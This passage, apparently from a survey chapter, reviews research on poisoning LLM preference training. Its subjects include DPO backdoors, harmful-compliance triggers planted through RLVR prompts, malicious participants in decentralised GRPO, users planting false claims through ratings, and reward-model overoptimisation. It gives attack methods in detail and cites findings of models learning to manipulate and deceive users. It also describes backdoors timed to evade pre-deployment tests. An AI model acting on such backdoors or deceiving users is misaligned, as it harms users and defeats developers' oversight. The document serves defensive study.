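Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated Rando and Tramèr's backdoor attack with DPO in place of PPO. They used the same harmlessness data and trained three 7-billion-parameter models. They report that the attack worked with 0.5% of the data poisoned, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

For the 0.5% result, the attacker picked the most influential pairs, while the PPO figure comes from random ones. With random pairs, DPO also needed 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned, and DPO and PPO gave similar results in a direct test at 10%.

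To find influential pairs, the attacker first trains a DPO model on clean data. They then score each pair by the reward gap that this model implies between the two answers:

$$\beta\,(\rho_w-\rho_l)$$

where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the amounts by which clean training raised the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer above their values in the reference model.

The linear theory suggests why poisoning the highest-scoring pairs works. In a log-linear policy, the score equals $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot v$, where $\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the change honest training made to the parameters. Flipping a label shifts the gradient by $\beta v$, so flipping the highest-scoring pairs counteracts that change most strongly.

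The table shows the strength of the backdoor after five passes over the data, measured as the difference between the scores a clean reward model gave to answers with and without the trigger.

| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, chosen | 1%, chosen | 4%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

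By this measure, 0.5% of chosen pairs did less damage than 4% of random ones on every model, and matching the random pairs took about 1%. GPT-4's ratings of the Llama model were closer to the headline claim. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, 0.5% chosen scored 3.42 and 4% random scored 3.43. Choosing the pairs therefore let the attacker use between four and eight times fewer of them.

This reduction requires access to the model and a clean copy of the data. Pairs that were influential for one model were often unimportant for another. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential pairs, and Llama shared almost none with either. An annotator who does not know which model the developer will train therefore could not rely on a list of influential pairs. The attack also required far more poisoned data without a trigger. Even with chosen pairs, it took poisoning 25% of the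 data to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random.

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-step training makes this kind of selection less effective, citing Rando and Tramèr's finding that choosing the most harmful conversations gave little advantage.

Sanderson and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more directly, using the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same Anthropic data for both. With clean fine-tuning data and randomly chosen pairs, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data made the model comply with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests, and poisoning 2% raised this to 100%. Under PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect. For this model at least, DPO was easier to poison even without careful selection. It is unclear why random poisoning took so much more data in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and measures, with Sanderson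 and colleagues counting harmful answers and Pathmanathan and colleagues comparing average scores.

### Two attacks on 21 models

In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. They left the fine-tuning data clean, and their trigger was an ordinary short question added to the end of the prompt.

The first attack, content injection, makes a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the trigger appears. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to insert the chosen term into the preferred answer in 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs. The second attack, alignment deterioration, makes answers to triggered prompts less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. The researchers swapped the two answers in 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each of these qualities separately. They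 favoured pairs of similar overall quality, where a swap is harder to notice.

Success in content injection is the rise in the percentage of answers that mention the term. Success in deterioration is the drop in a reward model's score for the targeted quality. The table shows the average success of each attack over its four targets, for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Family | Parameters | Content injection | Deterioration |
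|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B → 14B | 8.0 → 78.3 | 16.3 → 30.9 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B → 14B | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B → 7B | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B → 9B | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B → 9B | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7B → 13B | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that size alone does not protect a model. Content injection became easier with size in three model families and harder in the other three. The larger model deteriorated more in all six, perhaps because larger models start with better answers and so have more room to decline. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by no more than 12.

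The averages don't show how much the results vary within a single model. In Llama-2-7b, the attack raised mentions of Trump by 96 points but mentions of Tesla by only 4. In Llama-3-8b, mentions of Tesla rose by only 6 points with the original trigger, but by 97 points when the researchers used one that fits less naturally into a conversation. A low score in this benchmark may therefore reflect a poor choice of trigger rather than a model that resists the attack.

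Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a log-linear relation to $f$, the share of triggered answers that mention the target. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b they obtained

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r-7.41$$

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by $e^{1.43}$, or about 4.2. With 3% of the data poisoned, the formula gives a frequency of 4.5%, close to what the main experiment found.

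Other fits are less reliable. The fit for Trump in the same model gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a 3% poisoning rate, so the relation must stop holding before the term appears in most answers. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14b, the formula gives 6.5%, but the main experiment measured a rise of 65 points.

At low poisoning rates, this relation implies that poisoned data barely changes a model. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, for example, would raise Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla from 0.06% to 0.07%. Fu and colleagues nevertheless infer from it that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model.

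Changing the DPO loss made only a modest difference. With Llama-2-7b, the average drop in helpfulness and harmlessness was 30 points under DPO and 23 under IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the answers instead of always rewarding a wider one. The drop was 28 or 29 points under three other variants, including rDPO.

In another test, each prompt stated the current year. The researchers poisoned only prompts dated 2024 or 2025 and left those dated 2022 or 2023 clean. The trained models also gave less helpful answers when the prompt was dated 2026 or 2027, although neither year appeared in the training data. A model with this kind of backdoor could pass every test its developer runs before the backdoor's starting date.

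### Ranking an answer higher without writing it

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues study poisoned data that also improve a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use the data. With supervised fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded on at least 82% of new prompts containing the trigger, but DPO was much less useful to the attacker.

For the DPO test, the researchers poisoned 10% of the training pairs from HH-RLHF. They wanted the model to criticise AI whenever a prompt was about AI, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer criticised AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the criticism.

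| Model | Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker wanted | New AI prompts answered with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

A model ranks one answer above another if it gives that answer the higher probability. DPO trains this ranking, but both answers can remain very unlikely. Suppose the model starts by giving the critical answer a probability of 1 in a million and the neutral one 1 in 10,000. Training could lower these to 1 in 2 million and 1 in 100 million. The critical answer would then be 50 times as probable as the neutral one, and the DPO loss would be lower, but the model would write the critical answer half as often as before. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair.

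Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In one test, they used DPO to teach OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" as the reply to a single prompt. On average over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so raising one while lowering the other largely cancels out. The rest of the update follows the difference between their representations, which can favour a third word with the opposite meaning.

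The same thing can happen with honest data. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers largely prevented the drop. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected answers both became less likely on test data as well as on the training pairs.

Razin and colleagues expect displacement when the two answers in a pair are similar, as they deliberately were in BenchDoor. But Wu, Hong and colleagues measured only the gap between the answers, so their data cannot show whether the critical answer itself became less probable.

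Poor generalisation could also explain some of the shortfall. The ranking figure of about 99% comes from training pairs, while the 30% and 7% come from new prompts. Checking how the models rank new pairs, or what they write in reply to the training prompts, would help separate the two explanations. The researchers trained each model only once, and their fine-tuning experiments used other models and tasks, so the results do not isolate the effect of DPO.

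Ranking accuracy is generally a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, note that it ignores how often the model would write either answer. They prove that a model can improve on the DPO objective without its own answers winning more comparisons. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) finds that most leading preference-tuned models rank fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. The BenchDoor models probably did so much better because every poisoned pair differed in the same way, which made the difference easy to learn. A developer looking for a backdoor therefore has to sample the model's answers.

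In PPO, a higher reward directly makes an answer more frequent, but only if the policy already writes it sometimes. DPO data contain the attacker's answer from the start, but training may make it more likely than only one alternative.

### Adding poison before DPO

Supervised fine-tuning can make the attacker's answers more likely before DPO begins. Sanderson and colleagues found that the resulting backdoor did not survive clean DPO, even when they poisoned 4% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning. But a small amount of poison in fine-tuning did help the attack when the DPO data was also poisoned.

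| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5%, but these are percentages of datasets of very different sizes. For the refusals, 0.5% is only about 23 examples. If DPO used all of the harmlessness pairs, the combined attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the DPO-only attack about 640, so splitting the attack reduced the number of poisoned examples by more than the percentages suggest.

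The two stages reinforced each other when they shared a trigger. Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger in the Llama model to simulate two attackers working independently. A clean reward model scored untriggered answers 1.14 on average. The fine-tuning trigger lowered this to 0.44, and the DPO trigger lowered it to −5.23. Using both triggers together had about the same effect as the DPO trigger alone.

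They also tested a longer sequence in which PPO follows DPO. Clean DPO removed most of the fine-tuning backdoor, and a poisoned reward model could not restore it afterwards. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO with a poisoned reward model. A clean stage can therefore protect against poison from earlier stages, but not against poison in its own data or in later stages.

### Rewards without human labels

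Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO. They describe it as a method that scores answers with fixed rules, and argue that it is essentially robust to preference poisoning because there are no outside preference labels to corrupt. This is correct for an attacker who can only falsify labels. However, developers can use GRPO with a reward model learned from preference labels, which an attacker could corrupt. Rule-based rewards also cannot replace human judgement of tone or tact.

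Other attackers do not need labels. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who adds prompts to the training data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) considers one who runs some of the computers that generate the answers.

| Study | The attacker controls | The attacker cannot change |
|---|---|---|
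| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples and preference labels | The rules that score answers, or the computers that write them |
| Guo and colleagues | About 200 training prompts | The scoring rules and the policy's answers |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Answers from some of the computers, a quarter in most tests | The scoring rules and other participants' answers |

Each poisoned prompt used by Guo and colleagues combines a harmful request with a problem that has a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question. The prompt sets up a format in which a refusal ends the reply before the model solves the problem. The program that checks the answer works as the developer intended. It gives no credit to a refusal, because the solution is missing, and full credit to a reply that complies and then solves the problem correctly.

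GRPO turns these rewards into a weight for each answer:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a share $q$ of the answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each unsuccessful one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Guo and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt. If one answer complies and solves the problem while the other seven refuse, the successful answer gets a weight of 2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38. If all eight refuse, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

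As with PPO, the policy must therefore already comply occasionally. Guo and colleagues tried candidate prompts on other open models, kept those that sometimes produced a harmful reply with a correct solution, and from these chose the prompts with the most varied results. Without the first filter, attack success on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, fell from 64.5% to 32.8%. A model with no backdoor already reached 31% when given the trigger.

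Across five models and three kinds of task, poisoned models gave harmful answers to 61% to 76% of triggered requests, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety was almost unchanged. About 200 poisoned prompts had a similar effect in training sets of different sizes, as the linear theory suggests for backdoors.

Guo and colleagues also compared training methods and found RLHF the hardest to attack, because its reward model had to learn the false preference first and then gave the policy too weak a signal. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 examples to match the verifiable-reward attack on familiar kinds of request. On less familiar kinds, such as harmful tasks for AI agents, the verifiable-reward backdoor succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 39% for the fine-tuned backdoor, with 200 poisoned examples each.

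The attack has practical weaknesses. Its trigger is a long set of instructions, which is easier to detect than a word or short phrase. Guo and colleagues have made it work only for getting a model to give harmful answers. A developer who reads the training prompts might also be suspicious of a mathematics problem that comes with a harmful request.

### Answers from untrusted computers

In decentralised GRPO, independent participants generate answers on their own computers and share the text. Each then scores all the answers and updates its own copy of the model. A malicious participant can hide other content in a correct solution. The usual reward checks only the format and the final answer, and GRPO applies the resulting weight to every token, so it reinforces the hidden content along with the useful reasoning.

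Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of them malicious. An irrelevant phrase spread to almost all of the honest models' answers within about 40 training steps. An attack using the false sum 2 + 2 = 5 reached about 90% success. In programming tasks, more than half of the honest models' answers came to include a code library that an attacker could control. Another attack more than doubled the length of answers. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem.

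The arrangement of the work matters if there are few attackers. When everyone answers the same prompts, the attack fails at low rates of participation because honest answers dominate each group. When each participant answers its own prompts, the attacker supplies whole groups and can mix poisoned correct answers with worthless ones. From the GRPO weights, the total push towards the successful answers in a group is proportional to

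$$q\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

This is greatest when $q$ is one half, the share Blagoev and colleagues calculate is best for the attacker. In their tests of the false sum, where participants chose their own prompts, reducing the number of attackers barely weakened the attack.

Two defences each stopped only some of the attacks. The first checks whether the shared model could plausibly have produced each token, so it requires all participants to run the same model. It stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library, but not the false sum or the long answers. The second uses a 14-billion-parameter model as a judge and gives no reward to answers it flags as malicious. This also stopped the phrase and the library, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but their answers still became longer. The judge also rejected about 25% of good solutions.

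Blagoev and colleagues proposed a check for altered answers but did not build it. If every participant ran the same model, published its random seed and used software that gives identical results on every machine, others could regenerate each answer exactly and reject any that did not match.

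## Experiments: ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers

In the earlier experiments, the attackers could change part of the training process, such as the labels, the prompts or the computers that generated the answers. A chatbot's user can only write a prompt and give the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Hillel and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, tested whether a user could still teach a model something false. Many people have considered such limited access low-risk, because other users' ratings should outweigh one person's, and nobody can upvote an answer that the model never gives.

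### Rewarding a coin flip

One test concerns the "wag", an imaginary animal from an African jungle. A model would almost never invent this description, which would leave the attacker with nothing to upvote, so the attacker puts the false statement in the prompt next to a harmless one and asks the model to pick one at random. The attacker upvotes the answer if the model picks the false statement and downvotes it if the model picks the harmless one. In a second version, the attacker also adds the question "What is a wag?" so that the model associates the question with the false statement.

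An even chance gives the strongest training signal. Let $p$ be the probability that the model picks the false statement, and $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the log-odds. An upvote for the false statement pushes $s$ up with a strength proportional to $1-p$, because a model that already picks it nearly every time has little left to learn. The attacker can give this upvote in a share $p$ of conversations. In the other $1-p$, they downvote the harmless statement, which pushes $s$ up with a strength proportional to $p$. If both kinds of rating carry equal weight, the average push per conversation at the start of training is proportional to

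$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

This is greatest when $p$ is one half. At 1% or 99%, it is only about 4% as strong.

The attack can still work when the model picks one statement more often than the other. Zephyr-7B, the open model used for most of the tests, picked the false statement 68% of the time, which still gives 87% of the maximum push. Qwen2.5-7B picked it 47% of the time and GPT-5 43%. The researchers did not train GPT-5, and used it only to check that a leading model would respond to such prompts this way.

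The advantage of the coin flip comes from $p(1-p)$. Hillel and colleagues instead attribute the strong signal to the attack's selection of prompts for which KTO's implied reward starts near zero. But that reward compares the policy with the reference model, and the two are identical when training begins, so it starts at zero for every prompt.

No real user rated anything in these experiments. A script assembled the training data from statements generated in advance and assigned every rating.

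### Choosing a false claim and stating it

The main experiments used KTO, which learns from ratings of individual answers. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback. They then showed the model a false statement about an imaginary animal and a harmless statement, and asked which was correct.

| What the attacker did | Model chose the false statement |
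|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Rewarded the coin flip | 51% |
| Rewarded the coin flip with the question added | 65% |
| Put the question and false answer straight into the data | 97% |

The attack in the last row requires access to the training data, which an ordinary user does not have. It shows that preference tuning can teach a model new claims as well as a new tone. The attack barely changed the model's score on a short general-knowledge test (62.9%, compared with 63.2% before), so a developer who relied on such a test would miss it.

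A result of 51% is consistent with random guessing between two options. The coin flip alone therefore removed the model's strong preference for the harmless statement without giving it a clear preference for the false one. Adding the question produced a modest preference for the false statement.

Fake financial news was easier to plant, partly because it is more plausible than an imaginary animal. One false story was about an emergency rise in interest rates by the US Federal Reserve. Before training, the model chose the fake news 34% of the time. Training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones raised that to 73%.

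The results were much weaker when the model wrote its own answer to an open question. For both imaginary animals and fake news, the researchers found no effect in training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. When they poisoned half of 10,000 examples, the invented facts appeared in 16% of answers. A conference poster by Hillel and colleagues gives lower figures for large training sets, 11% for the imaginary animal and 8% for fake news.

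This failure occurred even though the model could learn the claim. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the data, the model gave them in 93% of its open-ended answers after only 200 examples. With the coin flip, it gave them in only 16%, even after 5,000 poisoned examples. Most of what the model learned from the coin-flip prompts did not carry over to the plain question.

The multiple-choice test hides this problem because it closely resembles the attack. In both, the model is given two statements and has to pick one, so it can pass the test by recognising the attacker's statement. A user who asks what a wag is does not supply that statement. The appendix also lists one file of invented facts for use in both training and testing.

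For the open-ended tests, Hillel and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value in the multiple-choice tests and trained for three passes over the data instead of one, because KTO could otherwise make the model collapse. The settings behind the strong multiple-choice results may therefore have damaged the model's ordinary writing. A developer would quickly notice such damage, although a multiple-choice test of general knowledge might not reveal it.

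GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.4 counted as poisoned. Tone and hints could add at most 0.3, so an answer had to repeat at least part of the claim to count. The researchers report that GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human reviewers in every case they checked, but they had used earlier disagreements to improve its instructions.

The attack was more effective with insecure code than in the other experiments. The attacker rewarded programs that skip a security check when they connect to a website, and the trained model left out the check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The attack probably worked better here because skipping the check requires only a small change to a program the model would write anyway, whereas the wag requires a whole new description. The researchers tested only one insecure coding practice, so others may not spread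 as easily.

The attack was much weaker with DPO than with KTO. It reached 11% in the multiple-choice test, compared with 51% and 65% for KTO, and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to KTO and conclude that the vulnerability does not depend on the training method, but the multiple-choice figures do not support that. They kept the DPO settings close to those for KTO, so better settings might have produced a stronger attack.

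### The number of poisoned examples and their share

The fake-news result leaves open whether a large number of honest ratings protects a model. The attacker supplied about 1% of the examples in that test. If the attack's success depends on this share, an attacker would need ten times as many ratings in a dataset ten times as large, but if it depends on the number of poisoned examples, the same 100 examples might still work.

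Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, provide the best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

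They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from ratings. This time the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave a similar result.

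These results fit the linear theory, in which a backdoor depends on the number of malicious ratings, while reversing a preference found throughout the honest data depends on their share. Promoting a false claim could resemble either case. Honest users do not ask about wags, so the name works much like a trigger and no honest ratings counteract the attack. But they do ask about the Federal Reserve, and if they upvote correct answers about interest rates, the attacker has to outweigh them. The clean examples in the fake-news experiment came from a general collection of instructions, which probably contains little about the attacker's headlines. The 73% result therefore suggests that unrelated ratings do not dilute an attack much, but it gives little indication of how many relevant ratings would stop one. It also comes from the multiple-choice test, so it does not show that the model would repeat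 the fake news in conversation.

Clean data can even strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with one particular first name. A second copy trained on these lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained that name, but still answered in English if it contained a different one.

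In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the hidden preference for German to either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The clean lists show the same task without the preference, and that leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the expected strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

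$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the strength is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76 if they closely match the poisoned task, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated.

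The strength cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which is 0.06 for 100 poisoned examples, however much clean data the developer adds. The model therefore predicts that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared with about 500 or more poisoned lists. A poisoned share that is enough in a large training set could be too low in a small one.

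Hillel and colleagues also report in their poster that ordinary preference data helps poisoned behaviour generalise. *Homeopathic Learning* offers only limited support for this, because general instruction data, the kind Hillel and colleagues used, completely prevented the German backdoor when it replaced the clean lists. In another experiment, on reward hacking, one general dataset raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 9.7%, while closely matched data raised it to 15.7%. These models also learned from example answers, and nobody has yet shown the same effect with users' ratings.

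The poisoned share remains a natural measure for attacks that make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They compared models trained on the same total amount of text, so the amount of poison rose with its share and their effects can't be separated. The 5% threshold for annotators who poison PPO has the same limitation, because Rando and Tramèr varied the poisoned share of a single dataset.

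### Getting a rating into a commercial model

Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may already have filters that stop this attack, and say they have contacted the major providers. Outsiders cannot tell what any such filters do. In the tested version of the attack, the upvoted statement also appears in the user's prompt, which is an obvious clue. A developer could discard such ratings, but this would also remove honest ratings from people who had asked the model to quote or edit a text.

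Developers also decide how many ratings to use. Suppose an attacker needs 100 poisoned examples in the training data, but the developer trains on a random 1% of rated conversations. The attacker then has to rate about 10,000 answers. If the developer also accepted at most 200 conversations per account, as OpenAI did with prompts for InstructGPT, the attacker would need 50 accounts. As a service grows, the attacker may therefore have to submit more ratings, even if the number of poisoned examples needed in the training data stays constant.

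A rating may also influence training only indirectly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in public use, reports that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so the predictors could learn to score flattery highly. The predictors also gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions. After one version of the chatbot failed, its developers used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. In a system like this, false ratings could help a claim about wags rank first, but only if the model had already written it in a candidate answer.

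Other developers have used ratings more directly, as OpenAI did in the sycophantic GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Even then, a false claim might not last. Hillel and colleagues describe the changes as persistent, but they tested each model right after training it on the ratings, and a commercial chatbot usually goes through more training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and that those planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. They did not test claims learned from ratings.

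If a live chatbot learned harmful behaviour from its users, the developer might struggle to tell whether anyone had intended it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a user praised the model after it had broken its safety rules. Training can also teach harmful behaviour when every rating is sincere. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users, some of them easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, although the experiment included no attacker.

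## Experiments: searching a reward model for undeserved high scores

An attacker can exploit a reward model even if every label behind it is honest, by submitting many answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer is then the one with the largest error, so the attacker can find it without knowing the reward model's weaknesses. Its expected error is 1.5 with 10 answers, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

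Real answers differ in quality, so the same search also finds better ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality and error are both normally distributed, the top-scoring answer's lead over the average score comes from each in proportion to its variance. If the variances are equal, the top-scoring of 100 answers is 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and its score also exaggerates its quality by 1.8. More search then always improves the answer, but by only half as much as the score rises. More search can make answers worse only if the errors follow a different pattern.

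### Why a larger search can lower quality

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is terrible, with a quality of −3, but always gets the reward model's top score. The other 999 follow the pattern above and have an average quality of 0.

| Answers searched | Winner's quality without the blind spot | Chance of meeting the blind spot | Winner's quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.32 |
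| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −1.05 |

The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is worse on average than one picked at random. Testing the reward model on ordinary pairs would hardly reveal the flaw, because only about one pair in 500 contains an answer with an undeserved high score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the general case. Let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of answers at score quantile $u$, so that $Q(0.99)$ is the quality of answers that outscore 99% of the others. The winner's expected quality is

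$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ concentrates on the highest scores as $N$ grows. With 64 answers, nearly half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Quality can therefore fall with more search only if $Q$ decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are worse than lower-scoring ones.

Whether this happens depends on how often large errors occur. An extremely high score could come from an excellent answer or an enormous error. If errors are normally distributed, an enormous error is so unlikely that the answer is probably excellent. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, a slightly larger error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so the score is weak evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's quality eventually falls back to the average in the heavy-tailed case, provided that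 quality has an upper and lower limit and errors are independent of it. They also show that normally distributed errors can push the winner's quality below the average if the reward model is least reliable on bad answers.

To see how common this is, they tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt whose correctness was already known. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the answers overall. The six exceptions were all in programming. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points for Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, and by 8 points for Nemotron-340B.

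A developer who has correct answers to test against can find such cases and limit $N$. This limit raised accuracy on average by 9 points in the six bad combinations and by just under 1 point across all 65, measured on questions that Gui and colleagues had not used to set it. An ordinary measure of how well the reward model ranks answers predicted the failures about as well as their own measure. Neither measure can rule out a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000, which a test with 32 answers per prompt would probably miss.

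### Overoptimisation

Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone, but the answers it selects follow a different distribution from those the policy writes. If no two answers have the same score, the KL distance between the two distributions is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the best of $N$ answers multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ for them, the distance is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. This gives 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in $N$ adds at most 2.3.

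Gao and colleagues used this distance to measure how far a developer can push a reward model before quality falls. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model provided the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimised a policy against them. The gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, two curves fitted the results:

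$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaks at $d=2$, or about 150 answers, the search loses all its gains at about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy because, without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needs more KL than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or damage.

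Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. The KL penalty only made training stop earlier along the same curve, without improving the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

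They found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the task as a choice among normally distributed answers. With $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to the prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. A developer with ten times as many comparisons should therefore allow only about 2.3 more units of KL, which for best-of-N means searching ten times as many answers.

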